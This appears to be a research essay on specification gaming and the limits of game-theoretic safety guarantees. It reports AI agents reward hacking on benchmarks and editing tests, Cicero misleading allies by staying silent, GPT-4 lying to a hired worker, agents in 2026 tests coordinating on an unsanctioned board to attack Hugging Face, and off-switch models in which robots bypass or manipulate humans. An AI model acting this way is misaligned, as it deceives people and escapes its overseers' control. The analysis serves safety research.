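A longer sample would have exposed this circuit, but it wouldn't have stopped evolution from using the circuit's surroundings. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in real hardware may use any physical property that affects the circuit, anywhere in its environment. This circuit would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched the computers off.

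In StarCraft II, a war game, learning agents raised their scores with help from another program. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) uses small battles from the game to test whether separate learning agents, each controlling one unit, can cooperate. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments that gave the agents no extra reward for partial progress. The scores rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles. The units were running out of the area in which the agents controlled them, and the computer player built into StarCraft II then took over and fought quite well. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

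Moving a unit was a listed action and winning was the designers' goal, but their model of the game left out a player. A proof about how the trained agents behave in battle would not have helped, because those agents weren't in the battle.

### Listed actions used in unexpected ways

In another version of the same StarCraft benchmark, the agents engaged in specification gaming without outside help. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents learned to hold off the final blow, let the shield recover and hit it again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it straight away earns 150 points, but letting the shield recover four times first earns 350. The designers later patched the reward.

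Cicero, a program that Meta AI introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their armies at the same time. Its designers made its messages match its plans so that it would generally not lie about what it was about to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who took part in the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero was about to attack an ally, it would generate honest messages about its plan, but a filter would reject them all as bad strategy, so the ally heard nothing. Afterwards Cicero often apologized for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often accepted this and went on cooperating.

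Zijlstra's explanation for the apology is that people in the training data often wrote something like it after a silence. Suppose the designers had proved that every message about Cicero's plans was true. The proof could have held for the whole game, and the attack would still have surprised the ally, because the guarantee covered only the content of messages and Cicero always had the option of saying nothing.

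PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, went wrong in a way that is easier to analyse as a game. One learner, the adversary, sets tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designers want to train the protagonist and use the antagonist as a benchmark. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

This scheme favours tasks of the right difficulty. The adversary gets no reward if a task is impossible and both agents score 0, or if it is trivial and both score 10, as they might. It gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't do yet, which are good tasks for the protagonist to practise on.

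The reasoning assumes that both agents face the same task. In tests on simulated robots, the researchers let the adversary change a joint's resistance during an attempt, and training failed. The adversary seemed to detect which agent it was facing. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. That can produce a 10-point gap without teaching the protagonist anything.

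The researchers did not determine exactly how the adversary distinguished the two agents. Perhaps the agents had developed different ways of moving, so the robot's state revealed which one was controlling it. The antagonist may even have learned to return to states the adversary could identify, since both gained from a wider gap.

The adversary applied only forces that the designers had made available, but the designers hadn't accounted for its ability to tell the two agents apart. A strategy specifies an action for each situation, so a player who can distinguish more situations has more strategies, even with the same moves. Suppose the adversary can apply either a weak force or a strong one. It has two deterministic strategies if it can't tell the agents apart and four if it can. One of the extra strategies is "weak for the antagonist, strong for the protagonist". The designers could rule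 out both additional strategies by making the adversary choose the forces in advance and then applying the same forces to both agents.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A learned Go player can have a serious weakness even though the game's rules are complete and both players see the whole board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes agents trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In their best-known attack, KataGo misjudges a group of stones that forms a closed ring. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches possible continuations for 10 million steps, called visits, per move. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

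KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from known attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes how researchers took an agent that had already learned a ring attack and trained it further against the May 2024 version of KataGo. The resulting agent used a larger, more oblong ring than the original and won 56% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits per move.

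Adversarial training gave KataGo some protection. The original attack won more often against a version without it, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Attackers also generally win less often when KataGo searches for longer. But KataGo still lost more than half its games to this one opponent, while remaining far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

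Game theorists call this kind of weakness *exploitability*, meaning how much more than the game's fair value a best-responding opponent can win against a fixed strategy. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a program like KataGo on a full-sized board. A trained attacker establishes only a minimum, because a better attacker might exist, and a long record of victories over strong players doesn't establish a maximum. The proof for Othello does, but KataGo had no such proof, and a longer list of legal moves would not have supplied one.

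### Repeated games and pricing

A designer can also list every move correctly but model only one round of a game that the players will repeat. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

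If the players meet repeatedly, they can respond to earlier rounds. A player who remembers only the previous round chooses a first move and a reply to each of that round's four possible outcomes. That makes five choices between two moves, or 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 strategies, again leaving out random ones.

Dharna and colleagues describe two experiments in which agents learned strategies for repeated games. Agents that trained independently kept defecting. With LOLA (2018), each agent considered how its moves would affect what the other learned, and the agents learned tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS (2022), learned extortion strategies, in which one player chooses its moves so that the other's best response mostly benefits the extortioner. Theorists had not described these strategies until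 2012, and the agents had no prior knowledge of them.

Cooperation between learners can harm others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers whose programs learned to set prices by trial and error. In the basic version, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They learned to charge more than they would have under competition, without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude. Undercutting was unprofitable because the other seller responded with a price cut of its own, after which both gradually returned to high prices.

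Every action the sellers took was on the designers' list of prices. But with 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible prices in response to each, each seller had more than 10<sup>264</sup> possible strategies. A proof that competition keeps prices low in a single round doesn't apply when sellers can punish each other in the next round.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far too many for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Language models may need fewer. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on such models reached high prices quickly, again without instructions to collude.

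## Language-model agents with tools

The pricing agents could only set a price, but many language-model agents act through tools. The model writes text, a program around it runs any commands the text contains, and the model reads the results before writing more. This continues until the agent finishes the task or runs out of time.

### Counting commands

The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* has three actions, but a language-model agent that can run commands on a computer may have millions. Suppose the computer has 50 programs, each with 10 on/off settings, and 1,000 files. If each command runs one program on one file, there are 50 × 2<sup>10</sup> × 1,000, or about 51 million, possible commands, and about 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of three commands.

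Large numbers don't rule out a proof, since Othello has more positions than that and Takizawa solved it. But the rules of Othello fix what every move does, whereas the effect of a command depends on the software that receives it, which may run on a machine the designer has never seen. An agent can also write a new program and run it, so the list of 50 programs can grow while the agent works. This makes the action set open in the sense used earlier.

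### Messages that change a bargain

An agent with few formal moves can still do a great deal if it can attach messages to them. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had pairs of language models bargain over coffee beans for five turns. The four moves were to make an offer, counter, accept or walk away. The seller had 10 beans and valued them at $4 each, while the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. A seller who walks away keeps beans worth $40, which is its worst-case guarantee. When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without special instructions, both sides profited every time.

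The researchers then used a language model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining tactics for the buyer. In one, the buyer cites an invented treaty that caps the price at $2 a bean. A seller who believes this and sells all 10 beans ends up with $20 instead of $40. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

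The seller could have walked away every time, so the $40 guarantee was correct for a seller who follows the right strategy. The messages changed the seller's strategy, and the payoffs don't describe that effect. Restricting the buyer to legal moves wouldn't have helped, because offering $2 is legal. Huang and colleagues generated the tactics to find weaknesses, so the rates don't apply to ordinary buyers. They expect a human seller to dismiss such claims, but all the sellers in the experiment were models.

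### Research tasks that nobody designed as traps

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found reward hacking in tests it had built for another purpose. The tasks involved software and AI research, and the designers had tried to make them hard to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI model. On HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of harder research problems, METR counted 39 hacks in 128 runs, or 30.4%.

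All 39 hacks came from three tasks, and one of those tasks accounted for 21 hacks in 21 runs. It asked for a faster script, and o3 computed the answer in advance so that the script only appeared fast. METR read every run of those three tasks. In the other 55 runs it checked only suspiciously high scores, so it could have missed failed attempts. The gap in hacking between the two task collections may exist because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring program, but RE-Bench also had harder tasks and different software around the model.

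Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this hacking. After one hack, METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, and the answer was "no" in 10 of 10 trials. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, also found hacking in 10 of 10 runs, but a more situational instruction reduced this to 3 of 10.

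METR also paid people to score as highly as possible on its tasks, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

### Tests that only a violation can pass

It can be hard to tell a hack from a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks that came with a written description and unit tests, which are small checks that run the finished code, and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They instructed the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed the tests had violated its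 instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on repairs to real software projects when the researchers had altered a single expected result, and 54% when they had instead added a check that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one altered result.

The instructions also forbade the agents to modify the tests. Some modified them anyway, but Zhong and colleagues identified three other methods that left the test files alone. An agent could write code that recognised the tested inputs and treated them specially, returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or tracked earlier calls and changed its answer. GPT-5 and o3 each used all four methods regularly on the tasks with contradictory checks. Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly relied on editing them, but it didn't stop the other methods.

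Changes to the instructions made a large difference in some cases:

| Model and task type | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter prompt | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | Stricter prompt | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | Option to stop and call a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, software repairs | Option to stop and call a human | 49% | 12% |

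All four rows concern tasks with contradictory checks. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating by the agents in the experiment, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks.

These percentages apply to impossible tasks, which the researchers created to provoke cheating. If 2% of a company's programming tasks had contradictory tests and its agent cheated on 54% of those, that would add about one violation per 100 tasks to any cheating on solvable tasks.

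### Why the rates differ so much

*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, such as near-copies of test examples in the data. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Of the seven agents tested, five had rates above 50%. In half the runs, the prompt included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would fail on new data, but this didn't reliably reduce hacking.

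On the tool-using tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never hacked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. The two benchmarks offer different opportunities and may count different conduct as hacking, so these results don't establish that Anthropic's models became much worse between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one of the *BAITBENCH* tasks, for instance, agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate models. The judging instructions did not count reading the answers as a hack if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leak and scored near chance on new data. The recorded hacking rate on that task was 16.3%, and would have been higher under a stricter rule.

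Most of these tasks involve code, but the behaviour also occurs elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, including customer service and sales. In the customer service setting, the model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its average rating by withholding the link from angry customers. If a model withheld it from 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, the researchers would record a gaming rate of 20%. As with Cicero's silences in Diplomacy, the model gains by leaving something out. Every model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least often.

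They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed 32% to 170% more often than the other. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Because each pair shares a starting model, this is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison between companies. But some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the less-trained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

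Games are another way to test for violations, because their rules are clear. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite work by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) on models that exploited a chess task and by Malmqvist (2025) on tic-tac-toe, but call these toy settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested agents on Wordle, a word-guessing game they could win by finding the hidden solution instead of guessing it. Each agent played sequences of 10 games and remembered the earlier ones, and the researchers ran 20 sequences per model. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never hacked the game. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, often after several games, and once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. The agents were learning from the record of earlier games, so a designer who tested only the first game would often have missed the hack.

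### Whether newer models do it less

Some companies have reduced some kinds of hacking, but the evidence doesn't show a steady decline across models and tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less improvement, and more capable models generally cheated more on the software-repair tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports no significant trend over time on a fixed set of 154 coding problems, nine of them ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model Zhong and colleagues tested, had the highest hacking rate in *BAITBENCH*.

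A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitors based on language models caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the software repairs.

None of these studies sampled the everyday tasks people give agents. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer who complained that an assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug, but such complaints don't show how often this happens.

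### Evaluators as part of the environment

Some hacks affect the program that assigns the scores. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The researchers wanted puzzles that covered many combinations of ten skills. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The collection looked highly varied until the researchers read the code. They fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labeller.

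A search for prompts that would make a chatbot produce unsafe answers failed in a similar way. A classifier scored the answers, and the search found prompts so strange that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe. The collection filled up with these prompts instead of ones that revealed weaknesses in the chatbot. The researchers then replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

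More skill doesn't always make such problems worse. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as finding a diamond. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward program counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when people reliably make basic tools, didn't come to rely on the glitch, because it could earn larger rewards that required real tools.

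Dharna and colleagues describe one staged test in which GPT-4 needed help with a step it couldn't perform. A worker hired online asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision. The researchers had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, but the model chose to lie. Some news reports wrongly presented the whole episode as the model's own plan. A list of commands the model can run would leave out whatever the model can persuade a person to do.

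A model may also recognise a test. When Anthropic staff hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of unrelated documents, Claude 3 Opus found it and added that someone might have planted it to check its attention. That did no harm, but a system that recognises a test can also behave differently during it. In a 2001 experiment, researchers tried to keep simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. They tested each mutant separately and discarded the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, and reproduction rates outside it began to rise.

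### Three measurements of one model

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

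| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts 10 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon below 16 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 70% and a horizon above 16 hours. Discarding the four attempts leaves three successes in six, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours. But discarding attempts left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

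METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting cheating as success can overestimate a model that couldn't. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. If a company's safety rules required extra precautions above a horizon of 50 hours, the company would have to apply them under two of the three ways of handling cheating.

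METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve the published post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A month later, OpenAI was using a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to evaluate several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model that it used only internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It could install software packages, but it was not supposed to reach the wider internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks.

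Both assumptions were wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

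A designer might have modelled the test as a game between one agent and one scoring program. Once the agents could communicate, each could base its next move on what hundreds of others had discovered. METR concluded that they achieved things no agent could have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. This behavior would have been hard to predict from a model in which every agent pursues only its own score.

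Impossible tasks played a large part, as they had in *ImpossibleBench*, though here nobody had included them to provoke the agents. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The results on stopping and calling a human suggest one possible remedy, but they come from short programming tasks, which are very different from a cybersecurity test that lasts days.

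According to METR, the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, and Graber's mean field model of the incident centres on this expectation. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. A designer who calculated payoffs from the real scoring rule would have concluded that no agent had a reason to attack, because the calculation would have left out what the agents believed about the rule.

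OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and identified four patterns that contributed to it: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines how hacking passes between agents in a simpler setting, where they solve programming contest problems. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that an automatic rule had labelled as hacks and confirmed that all of them were, so the rule produces few false alarms. The inspection doesn't show how many hacks the rule misses.

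The incident happened during a test of what OpenAI's models could do with the usual safeguards reduced, not during ordinary use. The test was not meant to find out whether agents would attack another company. The independent evidence also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports no unexplained redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

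### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in which the agents had internet access from the start. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these figures don't show which model was more likely to take such actions.

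To measure the agents' full capabilities, AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so they did not break out of a sandbox to get online. The implemented action set therefore included much of the internet, and AISI was relying on the agents to keep to the task. Some prompts were misconfigured, and Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what was prohibited. In some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't explain everything that happened.

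Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no purpose-built monitoring of the agents as they worked. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but that rate comes from a narrow test with the filters off, so we can't infer from it how often the same models would do this in ordinary use.

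## What one added action does to a guarantee

An unlisted action doesn't always break a guarantee. Suppose the shop also has a skylight that the guard can see from both doors. A thief who climbs through it loses a point every night, so the guard still averages at least 0 by tossing a coin. The window was a problem because of its payoff to the thief. Once a new action's payoffs are known, a short test shows whether the guarantee still holds.

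### Tests for an added action

Start with a Nash equilibrium. Let *s\** be the equilibrium strategies, u<sub>i</sub> the payoff of player *i*, and *b* a new action for that player. The equilibrium survives exactly when

$$u_i(b,\, s^*_{-i}) \;\le\; u_i(s^*_i,\, s^*_{-i}),$$

where s\*<sub>−i</sub> stands for the other players' strategies, which stay fixed. Against a guard who tosses a coin, the skylight pays the thief −1 and the window pays 1, while the thief's equilibrium payoff is 0. So the equilibrium survives the skylight but not the window. Nobody needs to test strategies that mix the new action with old ones, because a mixture earns the average of what its parts earn.

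Players may still leave an equilibrium that passes this test. Suppose two players each earn 2 from their listed moves, and both gain a new move that pays each of them 1 if both use it and 0 if only one does. The old equilibrium survives, since a player who switches alone earns 0 instead of 2. But both using the new move is now also an equilibrium, and a learning process could settle there.

A dominant strategy is one that is best for its owner whatever the others do. It has to satisfy two conditions:

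$$u_i(s_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(b, a_{-i}) \ \text{ for all } a_{-i}, \qquad u_i(s_i, c) \ge u_i(a_i, c) \ \text{ for all } a_i.$$

To stay dominant, a strategy must do at least as well as the player's new action *b* against everything the others can do, and it must remain best when the others make a new move *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is dominant. If the other player gains a move that lowers a defector's score by 10 points and doesn't affect a cooperator's, defecting stops being dominant, although the first player's options haven't changed. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium, as long as the new move gives the other player no more points than defecting does.

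For zero-sum games, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives the standard formula for the best worst-case guarantee:

$$v(A) = \max_{p}\, \min_{q}\; p^{\top} A\, q$$

The defender's guarantee is the highest expected payoff that a mixed strategy can secure against every attacker action in the payoff table. A new attacker action adds a column to the table, so the worst case is taken over more actions and the guarantee can fall or stay the same, but can't rise. A new defender action adds a row, which gives the defender more strategies to choose from, so the guarantee can't fall and may rise.

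The formula assumes that the defender knows about the new column and chooses *p* again. A strategy already in use can guarantee less. Suppose the shop has a side hatch that the guard can partly see from the front door. A thief who uses the hatch averages 0 when the guard is at the front and wins a point when the guard is at the back. The coin toss now guarantees only ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −½. A guard who knows about the hatch but can't block it can still raise the guarantee to −⅓ by watching the front two nights in three.

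In games that aren't zero-sum, a new ability can hurt the player it was meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* includes a game with two equally likely states, in which a defender can guess the state or decline to guess. The attacker chooses left or right at the same time. The defender's payoff comes first:

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
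| Defender declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, guessing the state is too risky, so the defender declines, the attacker plays right and the defender gets 3. Suppose the defender has an AI that knows the state and can reveal it privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess now beats declining, so the defender guesses. The attacker expects this and plays left, which leaves the defender with 2. In another game from the paper, a helpful AI that can make verifiable public statements lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5, because the attacker takes its silence as a sign that the defender is weak. Either AI could prevent the loss by committing in advance to say nothing useful.

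### What a guarantee ranges over

These tests require the new action's payoffs, which nobody has written down for an unlisted action. Some guarantees avoid this problem by covering every action that meets a general condition. The main types differ in which actions they cover.

| The guarantee covers | Example | It misses an added action if |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of actions | The guard's table, the off-switch game | The action isn't on the list |
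| Every strategy within a resource limit | Debate between AI models | The strategy takes more computation than the limit allows, or isn't an argument |
| Every action that meets a payoff condition | Contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of output | The action's costs or results break the condition |
| Every action that an enforced interface lets through | A computer that runs only approved commands | The agent gets around the interface |

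A guarantee can combine several of these. For example, Takizawa's proof that Othello is a draw covers a finite list of legal moves, and a working game server enforces that list.

With a broader condition, the designer still has to know something about the agent's surroundings, but the question is about computing power, costs or software instead of particular moves. That question is sometimes much easier to answer. For example, a company might know quite well how much computation a model can use but have no idea what arguments it will produce.

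### The off-switch game with a fourth action

The off-switch theorem compares three robot actions: acting at once, switching off, and waiting for the human's decision. In the earlier example, the plan was worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, so these actions were worth 2, 0 and 6 respectively. Suppose that making the decision takes up some of her time, which reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, to 5.5. Waiting is still easily the best of the three.

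Now suppose the robot can also learn what she wants in another way, perhaps by reading her old emails, and then act or switch itself off without asking. If reading the emails reduces its payoff by 0.2 and the emails are always accurate, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 = 5.8. That is more than the 5.5 it expects from asking, so it stops asking. In their model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. They anticipated this problem in their conclusion, writing that with other sources of information, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

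The emails may also mislead. If they give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, the new action is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) - 0.4\,e\,(10) - 0.2 = 5.8 - 10e.$$

Relying on the emails is worth 4.8 if they are wrong 10% of the time, and a robot that knows this error rate goes back to asking. The two options are worth the same at an error rate of 3%. A robot that believes the rate is 1% when it is really 10% expects 5.7 and stops asking. The human actually gets 4.8, which is 0.7 less than if the robot had asked.

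The robot can therefore lose its incentive to ask without becoming less safe. If the emails are always right, the robot no longer defers, but the human is better off by 0.3 and no harmful plan ever goes ahead. If the source is wrong 2% of the time, the robot correctly expects a payoff of 5.6, which is more than it would get by asking, but it carries out a harmful plan 0.8% of the time. A rational human would have blocked all of those plans. The design still meets a guarantee of a high average payoff, but it violates a guarantee that no harmful plan will go ahead.

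Other additions leave the theorem intact. If the robot thinks of a second plan, it can either propose that plan or carry it out unasked. If asking loses nothing and the human is rational, proposing a plan is always at least as good as acting on it unasked, so the robot never does worse by deferring, however many such plans it has. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified, which strengthened its incentive to ask, reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more plans to choose from.

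### Human mistakes and private information

The theorem also assumes a human who always makes the right decision. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that the robot needs only five numbers to decide. They are the probability p<sub>+</sub> that the plan is good, its average value if good (e<sub>+</sub>) and if bad (e<sub>−</sub>), and the probabilities r<sub>+</sub> and r<sub>−</sub> that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting for her decision is worth

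$$p_+\, r_+\, e_+ \;+\; (1-p_+)(1-r_-)\, e_- .$$

If she is right 95% of the time in both cases, the robot's expected payoff from asking her is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, the same as if it asked a perfect judge and lost 0.5 for asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 1, and the robot does better by acting without her. With these payoffs, she is worth asking as long as she errs less than 40% of the time.

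The same formula applies to a robot that slants its proposal so that the human always agrees. Then r<sub>+</sub> is 1, r<sub>−</sub> is 0, and waiting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as bypassing her. A robot that trusts her judgement loses 4 by slanting the proposal, so it still does better to defer honestly. But if the robot thinks she errs 45% of the time, an honest question is worth only 1.5 and a slanted one is worth 2. Whether the unlisted action is dangerous therefore depends on the robot's belief about how often she errs, which a list of its actions doesn't include.

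This robot is still uncertain what she wants, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a robot defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a version where the robot estimates the human's preferences from her signals. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

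The robot can also mishear the human. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice says "yes" 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Rob therefore asks, but the advantage is only 0.5. If Rob hears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, the advantage disappears and Rob should book the hotel even after hearing "no". Alice probably did refuse, but in that case the booking loses her only 5 on average, compared with an average gain of 45 if she actually said "yes".

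Neth also points out that the theorem relies on the robot valuing information. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may sometimes prefer not to learn more, because evidence can mislead. A robot with any doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly may also prefer not to, and correct updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth concedes that nothing in current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in such arguments, which equally limits what the objections and the original theorem show about present systems.

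Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational but let each side know something the other doesn't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her AI assistant knows whether the code for the job is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays both of them:

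| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from the version number alone. She stops the code on 1.0, where it would average −1, and allows it on 2.0, where it averages +2. Their average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. With her rule unchanged, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best joint strategy has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational human half the time.

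Letting the assistant send the human a message looks harmless. If it can tell her which code it has, she knows everything, the average payoff rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant can convey only part of what it knows, and one extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. They also prove that extra messages cannot lower the best joint payoff, because the players can still use any of their old pairs of strategies. There is no similar guarantee that the assistant will keep deferring to the human.

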